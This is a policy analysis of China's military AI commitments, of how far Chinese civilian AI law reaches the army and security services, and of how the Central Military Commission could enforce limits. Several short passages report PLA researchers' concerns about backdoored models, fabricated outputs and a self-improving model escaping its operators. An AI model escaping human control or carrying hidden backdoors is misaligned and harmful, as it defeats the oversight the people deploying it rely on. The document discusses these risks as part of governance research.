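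The statement's legal weight is also doubtful. A head of state can bind a country through a public statement alone, and the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done so by announcing an end to its atmospheric nuclear tests. But the court looked for a clear intention to accept an obligation, and the two leaders probably did not show that intention by stressing a need. Still, this statement comes closer to a real promise than anything else China has said on military AI. It concerns a specific act, both governments wrote it down, and the Chinese leader who made it commands the country's nuclear forces. The Chinese account lists Cai Qi and Wang Yi as attending, neither of them a military officer.

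### The papers of 2025

In April 2025 China answered a General Assembly request for countries' views on military AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' submission, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), repeats the earlier principles and proposes a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. The system could in theory cover powerful military models as well as weapons. But China did not propose an international body to do the testing, and it wanted each country to write its own laws according to its "national conditions".

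The State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that November. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China makes a rare promise about its own conduct, saying it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, China says it "advances its military intelligence", meaning its use of AI in the armed forces, in line with global military trends and its own defence needs. This creates an exception to the promise, because any government can describe what it builds as a response to its defence needs. China also gave no number or type of system that would count as racing.

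The white paper also calls for human control of weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions", which the PLA's commanders would want anyway. It lists the defence ministry among the bodies that help carry out China's treaty obligations on biological weapons, but its section on military AI names no body with a similar role.

China returned to the CCW in the same month. Its *Working paper* (2025) called the convention the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons and insisted on consensus and on a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". Consensus lets any country block a decision, so China was supporting a process that could not impose a rule on the PLA without China's agreement.

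At the convention's review conference in November 2026, its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. China's 2022 definition remains a proposal.

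### A Coruña, Shanghai and Washington

At the third military AI summit, in A Coruña in 2026, a foreign ministry official again spoke for China. Geopolitechs identifies him as Li Chijiang, deputy head of the ministry's arms control department. Li repeated the promise not to join an arms race and added a promise to "maintain policy transparency". China then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Jin Liang of *Beijing Daily* gave a reason beyond the strategic motives described earlier: China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to "prudent and responsible", which China has used in its own papers since 2021.

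Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July was broader. He wanted AI to be "always under human control", according to a summary by the state news agency Xinhua that the PLA's English-language website carried (China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026)). He also opposed "overstretching" national security in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. The summary does not mention weapons or the armed forces. Xi commands the PLA, but he was speaking to a conference of foreign leaders and did not give an order.

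In September Xi made a state visit to Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical official texts on the AI dialogue and incident channel. Both texts say the talks cover "risks and benefits", and neither mentions the military.

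The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the State Council used "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". The White House also expected the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council expected it "in" November. Since the accounts differ even on the name, it would be unwise to rely on one side's account of a promise about weapons.

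Berkowitz also found it unclear what kinds of incidents would lead either side to use the channel, or what it would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, at talks before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That definition could include an accident in a military laboratory, but the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, so the American side was vague too. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

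### What Xi agreed to in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, in public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI.

AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing it in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part each time a drone picked a target, so the swarm from the earlier example would break it. The swarm would comply with the last version, which would let a general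 order an offensive and leave every target after that to the machines.

It is unclear from the written record which version Xi accepted, if any. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same phrase in July. China's account is consistent with what Bessent described but does not confirm it, because it includes nothing specific about military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans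 in charge of military AI*.

The Lima statement was as short as the Shenzhen agreement, but both governments published its important words within hours, so anyone can now hold China to them. The Shenzhen agreement would cover far more of what the PLA does, since it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but so far the only evidence for it is the word of an American treasury secretary. Trump and Xi could put it in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet again.

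### Whether any of this limits frontier models

No Chinese statement on military AI limits the PLA's development of frontier models. Most of the statements in the table above concern weapons or the decision to use them, and a large model is not a weapon unless it is connected to one. None of the statements caps computing power or requires the PLA to test a model before using it.

China came closest to addressing the subject when it recommended "self-restraint" in research in 2021 and again in 2022, but the recommendation contains nothing that anyone could check. The white paper expressly allows the army to keep adopting AI, although its promise not to race might seem to discourage a crash programme. A military model that escaped its operators would violate Xi's demand that AI stay under human control, but that demand would not stop the army from training the model in the first place.

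## Whether civilian AI law applies to the army and the security services

China's AI rules do not cover the army's own AI work, and they give civilian regulators little power over the security services. The reason differs from rule to rule.

| Text | What it covers | Provision for the army |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Services offered to the public | None |
| Data Security Law (2021) | All handling of data in mainland China | The Central Military Commission (CMC) makes the rules for military data |
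| Cybersecurity Law (as amended from January 2026) | Building, running and using networks | The CMC regulates the security of military networks |
| Science and Technology Progress Law (in force since 2022) | Research and development generally | The State Council and the CMC provide for other defence-related matters |
| AI ethics review measures (2026) | AI research that may pose ethical risks | None |

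### Services to the public

Seven bodies issued the 2023 measures on generative AI: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, therefore helped write them, but the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the military did not.

In AGORA's translation, Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits the measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It also excludes companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A company could therefore build a model for a single missile brigade without registering it. The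 same exclusion covers a bank's internal model, so it is not specifically a military exemption.

The public-service test could bring a small part of the army under the rules. Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers such a service, so a military hospital that put a medical chatbot online would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether the CAC would try to inspect the hospital's training data.

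The older rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media have a similar limit. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes both as applying to companies that provide online information services, and the synthetic-media rules also apply to firms that supply those companies with technology. An army that uses an algorithm to rank targets is not providing an online information service.

### Data and networks

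The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, so without an exception it would cover whatever the PLA uses to train its models. The exception is in Article 54, which leaves the rules for military data to the Central Military Commission. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), the Commission makes these rules "according to provisions separate from this Law", which puts the army outside the statute. But the Chinese text printed below the English has 依据本法, "on the basis of this Law", which means the army writes its own rules but has to derive them from the statute.

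The Cybersecurity Law has no such phrase. Under Article 79, the CMC "shall separately regulate the security protection of military networks". CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the amendments that took effect in January 2026 and still contains this clause. The most notable amendments provide for state support for using AI in cyber defence and for making AI itself more secure. Like Article 54, the military clause concerns protection against attacks and leaks, and neither clause settles who may limit what a military model can do.

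Neither law has a comparable clause for the police or the MSS. Article 6 of the data law makes both regulators of data within their own fields. The law also requires them, as state bodies, to collect data only within their legal powers and to set up systems to protect that data.

The security services face different enforcement from companies. A company that breaks the rules on "core" national data faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan. If a state body neglects its duties, Article 49 provides only for disciplining the officials responsible. The Cybersecurity Law treats government networks similarly. Under Article 72, in CSET's translation, a higher-level or otherwise relevant agency orders the correction, and the CAC has no clear power there to punish an MSS bureau.

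Secrecy does not formally exempt anything from these laws. Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law applies the secrecy rules to networks that hold state secrets, in addition to the ordinary ones. An official would still need permission to access such a network in order to inspect it.

### The 2026 ethics measures

The measures on AI ethics review apply to research as well as finished services, which makes them the most interesting of the five texts for this question. The industry ministry and nine other agencies released them in April 2026. Universities, research institutes, companies and other organisations must have an ethics committee, or hire an outside centre, to review risky AI projects. Reviewers must ask, among other things, whether users can control the system and intervene in its operation.

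The final text has no exception for military work or state secrets. Certain projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health, a description that fits drones that pick their own targets.

The drafters still probably did not mean to include the drone. Under Article 22, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), centrally owned companies and central government institutes apply to the "relevant competent department" for the second review, and everyone else applies to a provincial authority. Article 33 defines the competent departments as departments of the State Council, so a PLA institute has no military authority to apply to. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) lists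 the eleven bodies behind the August 2025 draft, all of them civilian. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) describes the ten that issued the final version as government departments.

An institute under the Ministry of State Security (MSS) can apply to the relevant department, but that department would presumably be the MSS itself, which would then organise the expert review of its own laboratory.

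The parent statute supports the same conclusion. Article 116 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021) leaves other matters of defence-related science to the State Council and the CMC together. A civilian ministry that tried to apply the ethics measures to weapons research would therefore be acting alone in a field that the legislature assigned jointly to those two bodies.

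### Why the army writes its own rules

Chinese law has two branches below the legislature's statutes, one civilian and one military. The State Council issues civilian regulations, and its ministries and agencies issue rules under them. The Central Military Commission (CMC) issues military regulations, and the theatre commands and services can make their own rules, as the South China Morning Post explained in 2024. Regulations and rules in one branch do not outrank those in the other. Most Chinese AI regulation consists of agency rules, which are near the bottom of the civilian branch.

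The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the rules for making laws and regulations, mostly civilian ones, and covers the army in Article 117. Military regulations apply inside the armed forces, so the Central Military Commission could not use one to license a private AI company. A minor change in the 2023 revision updated the list of military units that may issue rules, to match Xi Jinping's reorganisation of the army, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023).

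Statutes are different, and an episode from February 2023 suggests the army accepts that they bind it. The CMC wanted its courts to be able to depart from parts of the Criminal Procedure Law in wartime, including the rules on arrest, defence lawyers and trial. It asked the legislature's standing committee for permission, though it could have issued an order. According to NPC Observer's *The Content and Context of Chinese Military’s New Authority*, the CMC probably regarded this permission as a legal and political necessity. It would have had little need to ask if it believed that statutes did not bind it.

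The outcome is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain the army by statute. The legislature gave its permission the same month, on condition that military courts keep to the basic principles of criminal law, but left the specific measures to the CMC (National People's Congress, 2023).

### Regulations with two signatures

A single regulation can cover both the civilian government and the military. The Legislation Law allows the premier and the chairman of the CMC to sign a regulation together if it concerns national defence. China has used joint regulations for arms exports, conscription and, since January 2024, drone flights.

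Drones are the nearest precedent for AI. Private companies build and fly them in large numbers, the PLA has its own, and the air force controls much of China's airspace, so civil aviation officials could not have written workable rules alone. Advanced AI is similar because companies and the army want the same chips, engineers and models. Article 116 would be an obvious legal basis for a joint regulation on military AI research.

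The drawback is that the CMC has to agree. It can refuse to sign, or sign only a text that sends every military case to a military office. The army also has a strong bargaining position because its authority over civilians has grown. The 2020 revision of the defence law allowed the CMC to mobilise civilian resources, as Minnie Chan reported in the South China Morning Post. No civilian agency gained a matching power over military resources.

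### A licence for large training runs

Suppose the State Council issues a regulation that requires "any organisation" in mainland China to obtain a licence for every training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (an illustrative figure), and puts the CAC in charge. The CAC could not create the licence itself, because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let agencies create new licences through their own rules.

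A private laboratory that wants to train a new model needs the licence. The CAC can refuse the licence, inspect the laboratory and stop the training run. On paper, this applies even if the PLA ordered the model, because the requirement depends on the size of the run, not the customer. In practice, the CAC might license a model without knowing its purpose because of military secrecy.

The laboratory then publishes the model, and a PLA unit downloads it and runs it on its own machines. The unit needs no licence, because it has trained nothing. Adapting the model to military data would normally take far less computing than the original run, so it would stay below the threshold. The regulation still affects the unit indirectly, because the unit can download only what the laboratory had permission to train. This indirect limit is probably the most a civilian rule can impose on the army.

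A military university that trains a large model from scratch is outside the regulation, even though "any organisation" seems to include it, because it belongs to the armed forces, which the State Council does not command. The regulation could hinder the university only if it rented machines from a civilian cloud company, which could be forbidden to host unlicensed runs. If the university worked with a civilian university, the partners might also be able to avoid the licence. The ethics measures require the lead institution to apply for expert review, and if the licence copied that rule, the partners could put the military university in the lead.

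The research institute of a defence conglomerate is a harder case. It belongs to a state-owned company, so the regulation applies, and nobody would have grounds to object in the case of a commercial product such as a traffic-control system. But if the institute were training a targeting model under an army contract, it could argue that Article 116 gives the State Council and the CMC joint authority over defence science, and that only one of them signed this regulation. That is a decent legal argument, and the CAC would probably not contest it against a supplier to the army.

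An MSS laboratory does need the licence, because the MSS is a department of the State Council and has to follow its regulations. If the requirement were only a CAC rule, the MSS could ignore it, because the two bodies have separate jurisdictions. To enforce the requirement against a secret training run, the CAC would first have to find out about the run. If the penalties followed the Cybersecurity Law, it would then have to ask the ministry's superiors to have the violation corrected.

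### What the law would have to contain

A national AI law, which China still lacks, is the most natural place to fix this, since a statute ranks above both branches. If its drafters copy the data and cybersecurity laws, they will include one sentence that hands military AI to the CMC, and the gap will remain. To close it, they would need something like the following:

1. This law applies to every organisation that trains or uses AI in mainland China, including the armed forces, the People's Armed Police, and the public security and state security organs.
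2. The CMC shall make measures for military AI on the basis of this law. They may be stricter than the civilian rules but not looser, and the same computing threshold applies.
3. A military contract or a state secret does not remove the duty to obtain a licence. Examiners with the necessary security clearance shall decide such cases.
4. The State Council and the CMC shall appoint a joint office that records every licensed run, civilian or military, and can order a run to stop.
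5. The CMC shall publish its measures, except for technical details that are state secrets.

A joint regulation could contain nearly the same text and might be quicker to pass, but the two signatories could change it more easily later. The second clause would be a smaller change than it may seem, because Article 54 of the data law already obliges the CMC to work "on the basis of" a civilian statute, though it sets no minimum standard.

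The army would probably resist the fourth and fifth clauses most, and without them nobody outside the army could tell whether its measures matched the law. Even the CMC's rules for making military regulations have been hard to obtain. When Xi signed a revised set in January 2024, Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military legislation* (2024) announced that it had 13 chapters and would take effect on 1 March. The CMC had not released the full text when the South China Morning Post reported on it.

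## How the Central Military Commission governs military AI

Chinese civilian law leaves military AI largely to the Central Military Commission (CMC), so the commission's own staff would have to implement any limit on the PLA's AI. Xi could easily announce a limit, but officers would then have to turn it into research plans, contract terms and test procedures, and a vague promise could easily be left out of them.

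### From a research idea to a delivered weapon

The CMC's Science and Technology Commission advises the army's leaders on which weapons to develop and brings the armed forces together with the defence industry. It belonged to one of the four departments that Xi abolished in 2016, and now reports directly to the CMC. Saunders and colleagues see the move as a sign of how much the PLA wants from civilian technology. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the commission, called the military use of AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. A limit on AI research would have required him to hold back the technology he was promoting.

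The Equipment Development Department oversees procurement and the research, development and testing of weapons. Xi signed new procurement regulations in 2021. Global Times' *New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries* reported that under them the CMC administers the whole system, the theatre commands concentrate on fighting and each service builds up its own forces. Saunders and colleagues found it unclear in 2019 how a similar division would work in practice for research and testing.

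The PLA makes the final decision on whether a weapon is good enough. CGTN's three-sentence announcement of the testing rules, *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), gives the rules' length (56 articles) and does not mention AI. Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, told Chan of the *South China Morning Post* that the rules' main purpose was to let the PLA make the final decision, since it is the consumer. He said the PLA could also take part in developing new weapons. At delivery, military representatives inspect what the PLA has ordered and decide whether to accept it, following a 2023 military standard on equipment inspection.

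Revised rules on weapons research took effect in March 2025. They cover quality, cost, acceptance, safety and confidentiality, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military equipment research* (2025).

The PLA also does its own AI research, including at two institutions that answer to the CMC. Xi's reforms directed the Academy of Military Sciences to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting. The National University of Defense Technology trains technical officers and publishes a good deal of AI research.

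Much of the remaining work used to belong to the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that this force appeared to control most of the PLA's resources and authority for developing AI. Xi dissolved the force in April 2024, two months after that testimony. Its successors are the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks.

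*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Information Support Force has had its own engineering university since June 2025. The PLA created the university by promoting a college of the National University of Defense Technology, and its ten degree subjects include big data and "intelligent vision". It is unclear from outside how the three forces divided the old service's AI work. An order about that work now has to reach at least three headquarters, when it could once have gone to one.

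### Who could stop a project

Xi could cancel any military project himself. Below him, several bodies have powers that could help to enforce a limit.

| Body | What it does | How it could enforce a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology Commission | Advises on weapons research | Steer researchers towards other work |
| Equipment Development Department | Oversees buying, development and testing | Put the limit into contracts and tests |
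| Military representatives | Inspect deliveries | Refuse equipment that breaks the limit |
| Strategic Planning Office | Manages budgets and evaluates projects | Recommend against funding |
| Audit Bureau | Inspects military spending | Trace money that went to a forbidden project |
| Discipline Inspection Commission | Investigates officers | Punish those who disobeyed |

None of these bodies, as Saunders and colleagues describe them, is responsible for stopping a system because it is too capable or too hard to control. The CMC would have to assign that responsibility to someone.

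The Central Military Commission's existing procedures suit orders about features of equipment the army buys. If the commission ordered that no drone may attack people without an officer's approval, the Equipment Development Department could write an approval step into every drone contract. Testers could jam a drone's radio to see whether it attacks anyway, and military representatives could reject any batch that lacked the step.

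If the CMC capped the computing power that any military unit may use to train a model, a laboratory at the National University of Defense Technology could still exceed the cap in research on its own machines. The procurement system would probably never detect this, because there would be no contract to review or delivery to inspect. To enforce the cap, the CMC would need an office that counted chips and computing time across the whole military, including its universities.

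### Where the military and civilian chains meet

In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which is separate from the CMC's own Science and Technology Commission. It decides on national research priorities and coordinates military-civil fusion in science and technology, and the science ministry acts as its office. *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC* (Kim 2026), a book self-published by a lawyer, describes the Party commission's role as "higher-level coordination".

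This Party commission could probably propose one AI limit for both civilian laboratories and the army. It would then depend on Xi, or on whoever spoke for the army, to turn the proposal into a military order, because its staff work in a State Council ministry and the CMC's departments take their orders from the CMC.

The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, a civilian agency within the industry ministry, regulates the arms industry. The Central Military Commission's *Regulation on the Management of Critical Military Equipment and Facilities* (2011) gives this agency the job of drawing up a catalogue of critical equipment. The definition includes important experimental facilities used directly for weapons research, which would arguably cover a computing cluster on which a defence conglomerate designs missiles. The catalogue could therefore be a starting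 point for a register of the arms industry's AI chips, although clusters at the army's own universities would probably need a separate list.

Private companies deal directly with the Equipment Development Department, which registers civilian firms as military contractors. It could require safety testing for registration. So far it has been more interested in letting firms in. Janes reported that it was trying out new registration rules to reduce paperwork for private firms and increase competition.

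### The commander's final authority

Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found no publicly available PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. He explains that PLA researchers tend to approach the subject indirectly because recommending policy is the Party's role. An officer worried about who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes might summarise Western scholars who share the worry, without recommending a policy.

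In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) examined more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in *PLA Daily*, the CMC's official newspaper. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or Party control. Lim searched the full text for Chinese terms on these subjects, then used combinations of keywords and nearby phrases to identify particular themes. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander, using phrases such as "the commander decides". Because Lim did not sort the articles by hand or with an automated classifier, he treats the totals as a measure of how often the newspaper uses certain language.

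He counted 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025, or 3.4 times as many. Articles that mentioned AI at all rose from 967 to 2,513, or 2.6 times as many. The affirmations grew from about 5% of AI coverage to about 6%, so most of the increase reflects the newspaper's greater coverage of AI. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so affirmations became only slightly more common within that group. Still, the newspaper has not dropped the principle as enthusiasm for AI has grown.

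The usual justification is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim found arguments about commanders and battlefields well over 20 times as often as arguments about Party control. He warns against reading too much into the ratio, because an officer who defends the commander's authority may also be defending the officer corps against political interference.

The principle leaves a lot of room for autonomous weapons. According to the articles, commanders may delegate limited autonomy as long as they keep the power to intervene. The swarm of 50 drones described earlier seems acceptable by this standard because its operator can recall it, even though the operator does not approve each attack.

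Lim acknowledges that *PLA Daily* cannot show what individual officers believe, because it prints nothing without official approval. He argues that it does show a position the army has repeatedly authorised and never revised. That is good evidence of official doctrine but much weaker evidence of practice, because a newspaper article is not an order. A brigade that let its drones choose their own targets would not be disobeying anyone by contradicting an article. Foreign governments also read the newspaper, which gives the army another reason to print reassurances about human control. A contract that required an approval step, or a test report on whether the step worked, would be much stronger evidence of practice than more articles.

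### Doubts about testing

Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to learn what Chinese defence experts saw as the obstacles to military AI. He concentrated on the 59 that discussed such obstacles. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and researchers in the arms industry wrote 16.

Some of them pointed out that no one could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face in war. Others complained that tests were expensive or could be dangerous, and that the army lacked common standards for them. They proposed standard datasets for AI-guided missiles and special test sites for unmanned equipment. Several wanted manufacturers to test each component before linking it to others, since a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

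The data were also poor. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised them. China had not fought a war in over four decades, so developers had to train their systems on data from exercises, which were smaller and less intense than real combat. Some authors also feared that people might not be able to fully control AI systems, and that a loss of control could escalate a conflict.

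Nearly all of these papers predate ChatGPT, and the army has since revised its research rules, so they describe an earlier period. Wang and colleagues at RAND reviewed more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. By then, army researchers were worrying about AI systems that make things up, hidden backdoors, and errors so unlike human ones that an officer might overlook them. Scholars at the PLA's Army Research Institute had developed a framework for rating how vulnerable different military AI systems are.

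Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI acting outside human control or of the risk of escalation. Their sample differs too much from Bresnick's earlier one to show that the army has since stopped worrying about these dangers. Bresnick included civilian scholars and papers on strategic stability, whereas many of the journals in the RAND study are technical, such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. Wang and colleagues say they cannot explain why these risks receive so little discussion. Army researchers may lack interest in them, discuss them only in secret journals, or regard them as a matter for civilian experts.

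Dishonest reporting could undermine even a good testing system. Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles that connect AI with the quality of its data. The newspaper mentioned fabricated data six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the CMC issued disciplinary rules warning against "fabricated training results". But Lim found no article suggesting that officers frightened by the purges might submit false reports and so corrupt the army's AI.

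He expects the greatest damage in software that relies on reports from people, such as figures on a unit's readiness, and much less in systems that learn from radar or cameras. Compliance with a restraint commitment would still depend partly on human reports, because even when a targeting system learns only from cameras, an officer reports that it passed its safety test.

### Whether the wish for control favours restraint

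The wish for central control gives the army its own reason to limit autonomy, as Kania's doubts about fully autonomous weapons suggested. In 2022 Metcalf judged that army doctrine did not allow an operator to hand control of a weapon to software, and Stokes describes China's leaders as particularly insistent on tight control of nuclear weapons. An order to keep a human in charge of a nuclear launch would therefore meet little resistance as it passed down through the CMC.

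The reason may not last, however. Metcalf thinks the PLA will probably adopt fully autonomous weapons once it is satisfied that it can control them. A promise made now would restrict the army little at first, and would start to bind it when the weapons became reliable enough for officers to want them to operate on their own.

That temptation already exists under water, where radio hardly works and an unmanned submarine may be out of its operator's reach for most of a mission. To deal with poor communications, some experts in Bresnick's sample wanted better networks and others wanted more autonomy. A rule that a person must always be able to intervene would barely restrict a drone over a friendly airfield but would severely restrict a submarine near an enemy port, so the PLA would probably press for an exception.

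Xi and his generals may also want different kinds of control. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, China's leaders might use AI command systems to bypass disloyal ones. According to Lim, Bresnick and two colleagues similarly argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that leaders who do not fully trust the chain of command may use AI to make up for weak and inexperienced officers. Lim finds almost no support for this idea in *PLA Daily*, but an army newspaper is an unlikely place to find it because few officers would want to say publicly that software could replace them.

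If Nouwens is right, the wish for control could lead to more AI in command. She considers an AI "command brain" a distant prospect, partly because of political risk and a shortage of trustworthy data. The PLA is nevertheless trying to buy some of the parts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviewed thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found requests for AI for command, intelligence and targeting.

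The wish for control gives the army very little reason to limit AI capability. A commander who keeps the final decision still wants the best advice, and a more capable model gives better advice without formally taking away any authority. The army's incentives also favor capability. Under rules that took effect in July 2025, combat effectiveness is the only criterion for military research awards, according to the government website gov.cn. Worries about backdoors and invented answers give the army a reason to test models thoroughly before using them, and it might well accept a duty to do so, but they don't give it a reason to stop training larger models.

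The army would have such a reason if it feared that a sufficiently capable model could escape its operators. Metcalf recounts that in 2019 specialists at the army's Academy of Military Sciences listed a self-improving superintelligence, which might even enslave humanity, among the risks of military AI. If that fear became common among the CMC's advisers, they could come to see a cap on training as a way to protect the army's own control. The army's publications currently show little sign of that fear, and officers would probably regard a cap as an order to accept weaker tools than their opponents have.

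## Whether Xi Jinping's command of the army makes a promise binding

Xi Jinping leads the Party, the state and the Central Military Commission (CMC), and the chairman responsibility system gives him the final decision on important military questions. If he promises a foreign leader that the army will limit its use of AI, he can order the army to keep that promise.

Few people dispute that Xi has the power to order the army to keep such a promise. But he would also have to know whether the army obeyed, and continue to want it to. A leader with complete authority over an army may still know little about what it is doing, or may privately exempt it from an order he gave in public. The promise also doesn't constrain the army until he issues the order. When Xi, in Lima, endorsed human control of nuclear launches, the Central Military Commission published no matching instruction to the forces that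 handle the weapons.

### What the chairman decides

China's 1982 constitution made the chairman responsible for the state Central Military Commission, but the Party's charter had no such provision until 2017. In the meantime the vice-chairmen, who were career officers, ran much of the army. In *The Yuan Stops Here*, Mulvenon recounts how commentators contrasted Xi's system with the "vice-chairman responsibility system" of his two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao.

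Xi changed this partly through internal rules, most of which are secret. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* reconstructs them from press reports, official interviews and Chinese journal articles. According to a 2018 article it cites, the chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, military budgets, and the research, development and import of major weapons. He signs every document issued in the CMC's name. A vice-chairman needs his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

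An order limiting military AI would therefore need Xi's signature, and presumably so would any large weapons programme that broke the limit. If China cheated on that scale, Xi would most likely have agreed to it. But he might never hear of a training run at a military university, because the people there might not see a language model as a major weapon needing his approval.

The system also has procedures for keeping the chairman informed. Lower Party organisations in the army must ask for instructions on important matters and report back on what they did. Inspectors check that they comply, and in 2018 the CMC sent six teams for this purpose alone. A third procedure is supposed to supply the chairman with verified information. Snape notes that too many requests for instructions can cause backlogs, and she doesn't claim to know how well any of these procedures work in practice.

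Mulvenon has doubts about how far Xi's control extends. In 2015 he found that the military press discussed the system only in connection with political loyalty, and he saw no sign that Xi was intruding into professional military matters. In *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*, Mulvenon (2022) quoted an analyst who reported that Xi visited the CMC's building at least twice a week and proposed some of the reforms himself, but still asked whether foreign observers were "too influenced by the press releases".

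### The order to give up business

The best historical test of whether the PLA obeys such an order is probably Jiang Zemin's 1998 order to get out of business. The army then owned between 10,000 and 15,000 companies, down from about 20,000 in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Military-Owned Businesses*. They ranged from conglomerates to small shops, and some smuggled goods. The order cost officers money, which a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would not.

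According to Mulvenon (2001), in *PLA Divestiture and Civil-Military Relations*, Jiang announced the divestiture decision to an enlarged meeting of the CMC on 22 July, and state television broadcast his speech that night with the generals sitting beside him. Within four days the heads of all four general departments had publicly endorsed it. A group under Hu Jintao, a civilian, ran the process with its own enforcement staff from outside the army.

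The senior generals mostly agreed with Jiang, because they were tired of corruption and wanted the army to prepare for war. The officers who managed the companies resisted, as did the regional commands that relied on the companies for part of their income. Some units handed over their bankrupt firms and hid the profitable ones. Others reclassified companies as non-military or passed them to officers' relatives. By December the army's leadership had to send four inspection teams of 30 people each.

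Beijing announced that month that the army had given up its businesses. The Los Angeles Times' *Military Has Given Up Businesses, China Says* reported that many of the changes were superficial, with a few dozen central officials responsible for thousands of companies, but described the transfer as a significant victory for Jiang. An audit in early 1999 found that the army had kept about 15% of its businesses. If that share applies to the 1998 estimate, the army had kept roughly 1,500 to 2,250 companies. In May 2000 officials still described the withdrawal only as "basically completed".

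The army also expected compensation, and at first got less than it wanted. For years it had understated its companies' profits to keep its taxes down, and the government used that figure to calculate the compensation. According to Mulvenon, only the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which led to bigger defence budgets, prevented a serious quarrel. He calls the army's behaviour "conditional compliance", meaning that it obeyed a difficult order on the understanding that the civilians would pay.

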